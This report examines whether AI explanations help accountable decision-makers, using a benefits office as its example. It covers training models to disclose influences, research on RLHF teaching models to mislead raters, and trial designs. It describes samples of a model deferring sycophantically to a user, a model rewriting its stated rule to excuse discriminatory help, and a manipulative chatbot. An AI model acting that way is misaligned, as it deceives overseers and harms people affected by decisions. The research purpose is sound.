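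A collective challenge requires evidence about many claims, which no single claimant's letter contains. The error count suggested earlier for the caseworker's screen (18 wrong register entries in 40 flagged claims) would do little to help a claimant prove where his own brother lives. But a welfare charity could use it to argue that the office should stop relying on the register, and a win would also help people who never appealed.

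One expert warned that an agency that made its decisions easy to contest would be "submerged" by requests. Some experts suggested involving citizens in the design of such systems, so that fewer people would find the results unacceptable. These are opinions from specialists recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, and no agency tested their advice. The agency might not receive that many requests, or the large number might be a sign that it had been making many mistakes.

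The caseworker can do little about a bad rule herself. She can correct the register entry, but she can't stop the model from counting cash deposits, and she didn't choose the cut-off of 0.70. If the claimant objects to either, she needs a way to pass the objection to someone who can change the rule and has to reply. Otherwise the office may restore his payments in July and suspend his neighbour's for the same reason in August.

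## Can a model be trained to explain itself to an accountable reader?

A caseworker who reruns a claim can catch a misleading explanation only after the model has written it. Developers can run the same test earlier and use the results to train the model to write explanations that pass. Several research groups tried this in 2025 and 2026 with language models that answer a question and then explain the answer.

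### Rewarding explanations that let a reader predict

The basic recipe turns simulatability into a reward:

1. The model answers a case and explains its answer.
2. A program alters the case, for instance by deleting one fact, and records the model's new answer.
3. A second language model plays the reader and uses the explanation to predict the new answer without seeing it.
4. The explanation earns a reward if the prediction is right, and training makes explanations like it more likely.

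Suppose a language model recommends suspending the claimant's payments and cites the cash deposits. When the program deletes the caseworker's remark "this looks like fraud to me", the model recommends a phone call instead. A reader who knew only about the deposits would have predicted no change, so the explanation receives no reward. An explanation that mentioned the remark would probably have received one.

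Nobody has to write ideal explanations by hand or know what goes on inside the model. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the recommendation was right.

### Training a model to mention a hint

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) applied the recipe to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They made altered cases in two ways. In the first, they added a hint, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, to a multiple-choice question and used the question without the hint as the altered case. In the second, a language model wrote related questions, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most.

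Most runs used 1,000 questions for training and 2,000 for testing. If the reasoning misled the simulated reader, the model rewrote it, up to ten times, until the reader predicted correctly. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

With hints, the gains were large. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the reader had detected 12 per cent of the answers that a hint had changed. After training it detected 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. The researchers combine the two rates into one score:

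√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

The final score on these questions was therefore about √(0.87 × 0.97), or 0.92. Across four sets of questions, scores rose by 31 to 48 points out of 100.

One question was about a woman who ate the doughnut her husband was saving for breakfast. The user added that they saw nothing unacceptable in it. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed and reasoned that the matter was minor. After training, it reasoned that the act was wrong but still gave the answer the user wanted, writing, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

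The training changed what the model disclosed, but the model still deferred to the user. Disclosure alone would help the caseworker, because she could delete her remark and ask again.

The related questions produced a gain of only about 2 points. In two of the four sets, that gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Training on either hints or related questions did not improve results on the other.

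Training was also less effective for hints *against* an answer. It raised a large Qwen model's score only from 53 to 57 when a hint marked an option as incorrect, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 when a hint favoured an option. A note in the claim file that reads "deposits already explained" works like a hint against suspension. If the note led the model to clear the claim, the explanation might not mention it, and an auditor who asked why the office had kept paying would not learn that the decision depended on it.

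Hase and Potts provide a small version of the experiment that takes about two and a half hours and $6.25 of computing, so cost is not much of an obstacle. Instructing the model to be faithful worked much less well than training it.

### Detecting an influence and disclosing it

A model can learn to recognise what influenced its answer without learning to mention it in an explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* added random words or hints to questions. It first trained two small models to answer yes or no when asked whether the addition had changed their answer. For random words, the correlation between their replies and the truth rose from −0.01 to 0.54 for one model and from 0.11 to 0.55 for the other. But when the same models explained their answers, they often wrote that the word had made no difference.

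The researchers then rewarded explanations that mentioned the addition only when it had mattered. This worked better, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.40 between influence and mention. The explanations also became shorter, perhaps because a short explanation is less likely to name something irrelevant. The researchers warn that shorter explanations may leave out context that a human overseer needs. So a supplier that shows its model can detect what influenced it has not shown that the caseworker will find this in the explanation.

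Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what a pattern of activity inside the model represents, what happens when researchers replace part of that activity, and how the answer changes when they remove a hint. They left the original model unchanged and trained a copy to explain it. On the hint questions, the untrained Qwen3-8B predicted the result fully correctly 9 per cent of the time, and the trained copy did so 83 per cent of the time. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 58 per cent after the same training.

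Li and colleagues conclude that a model has some privileged access to its own workings, but they still want people to check its descriptions of them by experiment whenever the stakes are high.

### Changing the explanation or changing the behaviour

If a model's account of itself does not match what it does, training can change the account or the behaviour. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tried both. ("CTRL" stands for consistency training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.)

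They began with a task that has exact answers. A small Llama model learned to imitate 100 biased coins. For half of them it saw only sequences of flips, and although it could imitate these coins, it could not say how biased they were. The researchers then rewarded it for stating a bias that fitted its own flips. If it produced 70 heads in 100 flips and stated a probability p of heads, the reward was:

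0.7 × log p + 0.3 × log(1 − p)

This comes to −0.69 for p = 0.5, −0.61 for p = 0.7 and −0.76 for p = 0.9, so the accurate report, 0.7, scores highest. On ten coins left out of this training, the fit between stated and actual bias rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin.

The second experiment was about which requests the model would refuse. The model wrote a rule of two or three sentences describing how it handled a type of request, and responded to a request of that type in a separate conversation. Eight AI judges, prompted to hold conflicting ethical outlooks, rated whether the response followed the rule. *Explanation training* rewarded rules that fitted the model's existing responses, while *behaviour training* rewarded responses that fitted its existing rules.

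In one example, a user asks for help with university applications, including flagging minority candidates who might struggle with the programme's "traditional values". The untrained model's rule prohibited promoting discrimination, but the model offered to analyse the statements. After behaviour training, it refused. After explanation training, it still asked for the statements, but its rule now prohibited only things like recipes for explosives. Both trained versions got a perfect score for consistency.

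To test the rules, another language model predicted how the small Llama model would respond to 400 borderline requests. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Correct predictions without the rule | Normalised gain from the rule | Correct predictions with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | −9% | about 71% |
| Explanation training | 73.2% | 81% | about 95% |
| Behaviour training | 78.5% | −29% | about 72% |

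Behaviour training cut the share of attacks that obtained harmful content from 15 to 0.5 per cent, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 10 per cent. The model's stated rules stayed vague, and the predictor did better without them. Combining the two kinds of training gave a gain of 66 per cent, and 3.5 per cent of attacks succeeded.

After explanation training, the model would give an admissions officer a more accurate statement of its rule, but it would still do the discriminatory work. She could stop using it if she noticed that the stated rule no longer prohibited that work. Behaviour training would improve how the model handles future applications, but it could not make an explanation of last year's decisions true. It also makes a model follow its stated rule even if the rule is bad, so someone with the authority to set policy should approve the rule first.

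A model can also easily achieve consistency with an empty rule. In early attempts, the models often claimed to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation. Pres and colleagues had to require the models to state specific conditions for refusing. They also chose judges with opposed outlooks, partly because such judges would disagree about vague rules. The method achieved little with Qwen3-8B because the model complied with nearly every request, leaving the judges few refusals to test the rules against. A benefits office would have the same problem if its model recommended suspension for nearly every claim in the training data.

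Explanations can also go out of date when a supplier updates a model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained a model on explanations of its earlier behaviour while constraining it to behave much as before. Where its behaviour changed anyway, its explanations matched the new behaviour 63 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Without the constraint, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Explanations can therefore stay accurate when a model changes, but the office has to check them after each update.

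### Explanations that misled the best readers

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour in ordinary conversations, mostly without planted hints. An AI investigator looked for odd responses, then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

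The researchers used thousands of these investigations to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, in two ways. In the first, the models learned to answer yes or no to whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Both models improved on new investigations, on conversations from a different source and on planted hints. On the new investigations, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversations.

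In the second, the models learned to write a full explanation by imitating the investigator's reports. Five other language models then predicted the effects of edits, with and without these explanations. The explanations helped the weakest of the five but made the strongest less accurate. The trained models' confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour were often wrong.

A strong reader can already predict fairly well from the conversation, so a misleading explanation can reduce its accuracy more. An experienced caseworker may be in a similar position. She might doubt the address entry until she reads, in a fluent paragraph, that the recommendation would be the same without it.

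Training also led the small model to cite hints that had not changed its answer. When asked why it had agreed with a user's opinion, it cited the opinion in 84 per cent of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 82 per cent of cases where it had not, up from 1 per cent of each before training. The larger model did better, citing the opinion in 61 per cent of the first group and 31 per cent of the second.

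Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of privileged access. A different model, trained on the same data, predicted the effects of edits just as well as the model itself. This contradicts Li and colleagues' result for the same pair of models, perhaps because planted hints are a much narrower task. If another model can learn to explain a model as well as it explains itself, an auditor could train an independent explainer instead of relying on the supplier's.

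### What may account for the conflict

Hase and Potts rewarded reasoning when it led a reader to a correct prediction. The models that misled strong readers were instead trained only to imitate reports, and a model can learn the confident style of a report without learning to be accurate. Their failure is therefore evidence against imitation, but much weaker evidence against rewarding correct predictions.

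The cases also differed. Real conversations are longer than hint questions and contain many possible causes instead of one obvious one, and the explanation may not address the edit that the reader has to judge. Even with the right reward, the recipe's gain in Hase and Potts fell from tens of points to about 2 on broader questions, which suggests that imitation was not the only problem.

The measure may also miss some learning. When Karvonen and colleagues looked separately at cases with a single clear trigger, the trained models identified it more often. The researchers consider this result preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training data and the test.

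To separate these causes, researchers would have to reward correct predictions by strong readers on the messy conversations. Until they do, the large gains with hints are a poor guide to what training would do for a benefits claim, where many facts could matter.

### Why approval is the wrong reward

Rewarding a model when readers say they found its explanation convincing would be simpler, but the model can then earn more reward without being right more often. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. The paper distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, how people with limited time rate it, and how an automatic stand-in predicts they would rate it. Training usually maximises the predicted rating, and the problem arises where that rating differs from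 correctness.

The same gap exists for explanations. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and consider three invented styles of explanation:

| Style | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 82 | 90 |
| Smooth | 79 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 97 | 81 |
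| Alarming | 20 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 20 | 40 |

Rewarding acceptance favours the smooth style, which leads readers to accept 18 wrong recommendations. A model can most easily persuade a reader who is about to reject a wrong recommendation by leaving out whatever made her hesitate. Rewarding trust or confidence has the same effect. In Hong and Roth's experiment with volunteers, explanations greatly increased people's confidence but barely improved their predictions. Rewarding the rejection of wrong recommendations is not enough either, because it favours the alarming style, and only the measure in the last column favours the candid one.

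### A reward for the person who signs

Some existing rewards come close to that last column. In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025), a model picks the better of two images, and a second model, the listener, reads the first model's reasoning but not its final choice. The first model receives 0.5 for choosing correctly, and up to 0.25 more as the listener becomes more confident in the correct image. If its reasoning convinces the listener of a wrong choice, it receives nothing beyond a point for correct formatting. But picking an image is a very different task from deciding whether to stop somebody's benefits.

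The following design for the benefits office is an inference from these experiments, not a tested method. Developers would take closed claims whose true outcome is known and plant errors in some of them, such as an outdated address entry. They would hold back the tenancy agreement that exposes the error. A simulated caseworker would read the recommendation and explanation, ask for any checks it wanted, and decide. The explanation's score might be:

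score = D − 0.1 × c − 0.5 × m

D is 1 if the final decision is right and 0 if it is wrong, c is the number of checks, and m is the number of influences that the explanation hides or invents. Developers can find these influences by rerunning the claim.

An explanation that sends the caseworker straight to the address entry scores 0.9. One that suggests five checks, including the useful one, scores 0.5. A persuasive explanation that leads to a wrongful suspension without any checks scores 0 at best. If the caseworker decides correctly after one check but the explanation hides the influence of the claimant's postcode, the score is 0.4.

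The score rewards detecting wrong recommendations and choosing useful next steps, but it does not cover whether a tribunal would accept the grounds given. Rewarding approval from a simulated tribunal would be a mistake, because it would again train the model to persuade. Software could instead check that each cited fact is in the file and is relevant under the rules.

The model should also write these grounds separately from its explanation of the recommendation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to change a text so that their own answer would change. When the prompt told them to first pick out words that looked like evidence, the results resembled human explanations more closely but were less faithful. A single polished paragraph could hide a mismatch between the grounds and the explanation, but if the caseworker sees a draft letter about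 cash deposits beside an explanation that names the postcode, she knows that something is wrong.

The simulated caseworker is a weak point because the model could adapt to that one reader's habits. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses several listener models in training, which should make it harder for a model to adapt to any one of them. But language models gain far more from explanations than people do, so the office would still need a trial with real caseworkers.

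The training cases are another weak point, because offices know the true outcome mainly for claims that somebody investigated, and planted errors, like planted hints, are artificial. The office also has to decide how heavily to weight each kind of mistake. The formula above treats a wrongful suspension and a missed fraud as equally bad. If managers quietly counted a missed fraud as ten times worse, training would favour explanations that get more suspensions signed, and the caseworker could not see this from her screen.

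## How would one test whether an explanation helps the responsible person?

The benefits office could buy a model whose explanations are faithful and still find that its caseworkers accept as many wrong recommendations as before. Explanations did little to stop the retailer's fraud analysts, or the hospital clinicians who saw heatmaps, from accepting wrong recommendations. Before the office pays for a trial, it needs some idea of why explanations fail, so that it can test one that might work.

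### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the likely benefit, and accept the advice unchecked when the effort doesn't seem worthwhile. If reading the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, as it did in many earlier experiments, the explanation does not reduce overreliance.

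In five studies, 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, but made no detectable difference in small and medium-sized ones. The same route written in words ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because participants had to trace it themselves. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the reward from one cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance.

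Unlike most explanations, a highlighted route lets a reader check the answer without knowing how the AI found it. The caseworker can't check an answer this way with "Cash deposits: large effect". A link to the register entry, with the date somebody last confirmed the entry, comes closer to allowing such a check.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express the same idea as a formula. Someone who weighs results against effort accepts the advice if:

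P(AI) ≥ P(own) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

P(AI) is the probability that the advice is right, and P(own) is the probability that the person would be right without it. λ is the effort of deciding independently, γ the reward for a right decision and β the penalty for a wrong one.

Suppose the model is right 83 per cent of the time, and the caseworker would be right 90 per cent of the time if she studied the file herself. Let the reward γ and the penalty β both be 1, and the effort λ be 0.2. The threshold for accepting the model's advice is then 0.90 − 0.10, or 0.80, so she accepts it even though her own judgement would be better. An explanation that halved the effort would raise the threshold to 0.85, and she would study the file. Doubling the reward and the penalty would have the same effect.

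Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that a perfectly rational decision-maker who had the case data and the recommendation would gain nothing from an explanation calculated from them. On this view, explanations help real people because their time and attention are limited.

Holstein and colleagues also tested paying people to think for themselves. They asked 180 participants to identify distorted photographs with an AI's advice. One group could earn a bonus for any correct answer they worked out themselves, and another could earn it only when the AI had low confidence. The selective bonus reduced overreliance and improved results, but the general bonus led some people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy. An office that rewarded caseworkers for every override could therefore expect some needless overrides.

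### Making people think first

Another approach is to make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs that do this. In one, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it.

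The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. The simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, people who simply saw its suggestion and explanation followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people with a forcing design.

When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time with a forcing design, against 8 per cent with an ordinary explanation. People without any AI did better still, at 49 per cent. Across all the questions, people did about equally well with forcing designs and ordinary explanations (57 and 56 per cent).

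Forcing people to engage may not work everywhere. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. Warnings during the conversation cut the share of decisions that followed the chatbot's steering from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent. When people also had to write a reply to each warning, the researchers detected no benefit over no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

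Instructions to think critically can fail too. *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a study of police reasoning that did not involve AI, encouraged some of its 293 participants to look for evidence against their own view. Those participants judged an innocent suspect's guilt no more accurately than the others.

Recent research on explanations is mixed. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, the AI's written reasoning increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports that analyses written by a language model made no significant difference when people predicted incomes or reoffending. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people used automated advice more accurately and made correct decisions faster when they could see the reasoning behind it. Information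 about the system's confidence had no net effect.

The effort of checking could explain some of this disagreement, since verifying a paragraph of reasoning often takes longer than accepting it. But these experiments didn't measure that effort, so this is still a guess.

### Does answering for a decision make people more careful?

Participants in the maze, photograph and meal experiments had at most a small bonus at stake, and none had to justify a decision to the person it affected. The caseworker has more to lose from a mistake, so she should check more often, according to the formula.

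Older research on automation partly supports this. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people using an automated aid made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students accountable for their performance.

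Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Experienced caseworkers may be similar, in which case another reminder of their responsibilities would achieve little.

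The closest evidence on AI advice comes from *Raising the Stakes* (2024), which reports that people rejected wrong advice more often when the stakes were high, whether or not they saw an explanation. Stakes are only part of accountability, though, because a person can lose a bonus without having to explain their decision. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an experiment that began in October 2025, varies people's accountability for an AI tool's errors as they forecast demand for a product. It runs until December 2027 and has no results yet.

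Accountability can also lead people to defer to AI. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* suggests that psychiatrists who worry about defending a decision may rely more on the software, but notes that there is little direct evidence from psychiatry. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, lists strategic delegation to AI to avoid responsibility as one of the risks.

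The effect may depend on whether the caseworker has to answer for the outcome of her decision or for the procedure she followed. She could reach the right outcome through a bad procedure, for example by suspending a claim without making a single call when the claimant turns out to be a fraudster. She could also follow a good procedure, phoning the claimant and checking the register, but wrongly continue payment because of a convincing forged tenancy agreement.

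An office that judges caseworkers only by outcomes will punish bad luck and reward careless suspensions that turn out to be right. If it judges only procedure, caseworkers may complete their checklists without much thought. Outcomes still matter, since in one ten-month forecasting tournament, people held accountable for their accuracy did better than people held accountable for their method. But forecasters soon learn whether they were right, while a caseworker may never find out. In a trial, researchers know the right answer and can examine the caseworker's reasons, so they can judge both outcome and procedure.

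### A trial for the benefits office

The following proposed design is based on these experiments, but nobody has carried it out. The office would randomly assign caseworkers to four groups, or "arms", which would all work on the same closed claims.

| Arm | What the caseworker sees on the invented claim |
|---|---|
| No AI | The file |
| Recommendation only | The file and "Suspend payment" |
| Generic explanation | The same, plus "Cash deposits: large effect. Second adult at address: medium effect." |
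| Role-specific explanation | The same recommendation, plus "Second adult: register entry last confirmed in January. Check this first. The score does not account for the claimant's letter of 3 June." |

The test should use real professionals, because using novices can distort the results. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors who saw only the AI's answer followed it 66 per cent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 75.5 per cent for people recruited online. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used novices.

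Each caseworker should stay in one arm of the study, because someone who learns from the role-specific explanation to check register dates will keep checking them after the explanation is removed.

The office would remove the names from closed claims and plant errors in some of them, as in the training design for its model. It would then run the actual model and explanation software on the altered files, rather than have researchers write the explanations by hand. In the maze studies, every wrong answer came with a route that exposed the mistake, but real explanations sometimes conceal it. Caseworkers could ask for more evidence and receive it after a realistic delay.

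The planted errors should include things the model misses as well as false alarms. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes 80 students who monitored simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew the instruments that contradicted the aid were always accurate.

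Even so, students with the aid handled more of the 100 events correctly (88.7 against 83.7). A trial containing only cases where the aid was wrong would have made it look useless. Such a trial would also make participants suspicious, so most files should carry sound recommendations. In the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, the system's first ten ratings were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

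For every file, the caseworker decides whether to suspend payment and writes the reasons she would put in the signed letter. Caseworkers in the no-AI arm must write reasons too, because otherwise any difference between the arms could come from the writing rather than the explanation.

Independent reviewers, such as former tribunal members, then try to overturn each decision. They receive the letter, the file and the evidence the researchers held back, but they don't know which arm the letter came from. They can overturn a decision because a stated fact is wrong, because the reasons don't meet the legal test, or because the caseworker ignored something important. Two reviewers should read each letter separately, so the office can see how often they disagree.

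### What to measure

The trial needs four main measures:

- *Errors caught*: of the files with a planted error, the share that the caseworker decided correctly.
- *Sound advice wrongly rejected*: of the files with a sound recommendation, the share where she went against it.
- *Time*: minutes per file, including any checks.
- *Survival on review*: the share of decisions that the reviewers failed to overturn.

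Participants in the no-AI arm have no advice to accept or reject, so the figures for that arm are the shares of the same files they decided rightly or wrongly. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes counting how often users correct planted errors and also assessing the quality of the evidence they look for. In the benefits office, the second measure might distinguish calling the landlord from checking the same register again.

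Survival needs careful reading, because a persuasive letter can protect a bad decision. The office should therefore report it separately for right and wrong decisions. Here are some invented results:

| Arm | Errors caught | Sound advice wrongly rejected | Minutes per file | Right decisions that survived | Wrong decisions that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% | 20% | 14 | 85% | 40% |
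| Recommendation only | 48% | 8% | 9 | 80% | 50% |
| Generic explanation | 50% | 8% | 11 | 86% | 65% |
| Role-specific explanation | 65% | 11% | 11 | 92% | 40% |

The generic explanation hardly helped anyone catch errors, but it gave caseworkers better arguments for their mistakes. The role-specific explanation made right decisions easier to defend without doing the same for wrong ones.

It also led caseworkers to reject slightly more sound advice. Compared with the generic explanation, it raised correct decisions by 15 points on files where the model was wrong and lowered them by 3 on the rest, so it produces more correct decisions overall only if more than one recommendation in six is wrong (3 ÷ 18). If the model is wrong less often, the office has to decide whether preventing one wrongful suspension justifies several needless rejections of sound advice.

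Guo and colleagues separate two failures that a single measure of overreliance would combine: relying on a model the wrong amount, and failing to tell when it is wrong. Suppose a model disagrees with two caseworkers' own judgements on the same 100 files, and the model is right on 60 of them and the caseworkers on the other 40. Each caseworker follows the model 60 times. The first follows it on 54 files where it is right and 6 where it is wrong, so she decides 88 files correctly. The second follows it on 36 files where it is right and 24 where it is wrong, so she decides only 52 correctly. The second caseworker needs help seeing which recommendations are wrong, not advice to trust the model less.

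Measuring this for each person would require caseworkers to record their own view before they see the advice. But that is one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, and it would change the behaviour the trial is meant to measure. Comparing each arm with the no-AI arm gives a rougher answer without changing that behaviour.

### How many caseworkers?

Suppose the office wants to know whether the role-specific explanation raises the share of errors caught from 50 to 65 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is no real difference and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. If every judgement were independent, the number needed in each arm would be:

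n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 166

Each arm would need about 170 judgements if they were all independent. But judgements by the same person resemble each other, because a careful caseworker is careful on most files. Twenty judgements from one caseworker give the office less information than one judgement from each of 20. If the correlation within each person is 0.1 and each judges 20 files with planted errors, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. Each arm then needs 493 judgements, or about 25 caseworkers, for a total of about 100 caseworkers.

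Those 20 files must all contain an error, since files without one can't show whether caseworkers catch errors. If only one file in four contains an error, each caseworker would have to read 80 files, which would take 20 hours at 15 minutes per file. The office could instead give each caseworker 20 files, five of them with errors. It would then need 170 × 1.4 ÷ 5, or about 48 caseworkers per arm, each working for five hours. Total working time would fall from 500 hours per arm to 240, because judgements spread across more people repeat less of the same information.

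A 15-point improvement is an optimistic target. In the hospital experiment with biased predictions, explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of accuracy. To detect a rise from 50 to 55 per cent, the office would need almost 440 caseworkers per arm, even with five planted errors each. Most offices don't have that many. Several offices could run the trial together, or a single office could decide in advance that it wouldn't redesign its software for less than a 15-point gain. If a small trial finds no improvement, the office shouldn't conclude that the explanation has no effect.

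Reviewing the letters would also take a lot of time. Four arms of 48 people would produce 3,840 letters, and two ten-minute readings of each would take 1,280 hours. Reviewing only a random quarter of the letters would cut this to 320 hours but make the survival estimate less certain.

### Why not just ask the caseworkers?

A survey would be far cheaper than measuring behaviour, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected subjective ratings alongside behavioural measures. But ratings are a poor substitute for those measures. A caseworker who accepts everything from a model that is right 90 per cent of the time will probably report high trust and little effort, but she will catch none of its errors.

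In the meal experiment, people who trusted the AI more also followed its wrong suggestions more often when they chose an ingredient to remove. Participants also tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. If the office picked the explanation with the best ratings, it might pick the one that let the most errors through.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as an attitude and overreliance as a behaviour, and notes that the link between them isn't linear. People may rely on a system they distrust because they are short of time. The caseworker with four minutes for a file might rate their trust in the model two out of five and still follow it every time. Behaviour can also change without people noticing. The warnings in *AI Watchdog* made people less likely to follow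 the chatbot, but they didn't report being significantly more aware of manipulation.

Ratings are still worth collecting because caseworkers will find ways around a tool they hate, and their comments may show which part of an explanation wastes their time. If they catch more errors with an explanation they dislike, the office should try to make it less tiresome. It would then have to test the new version, because the tiresome part may have made them check.
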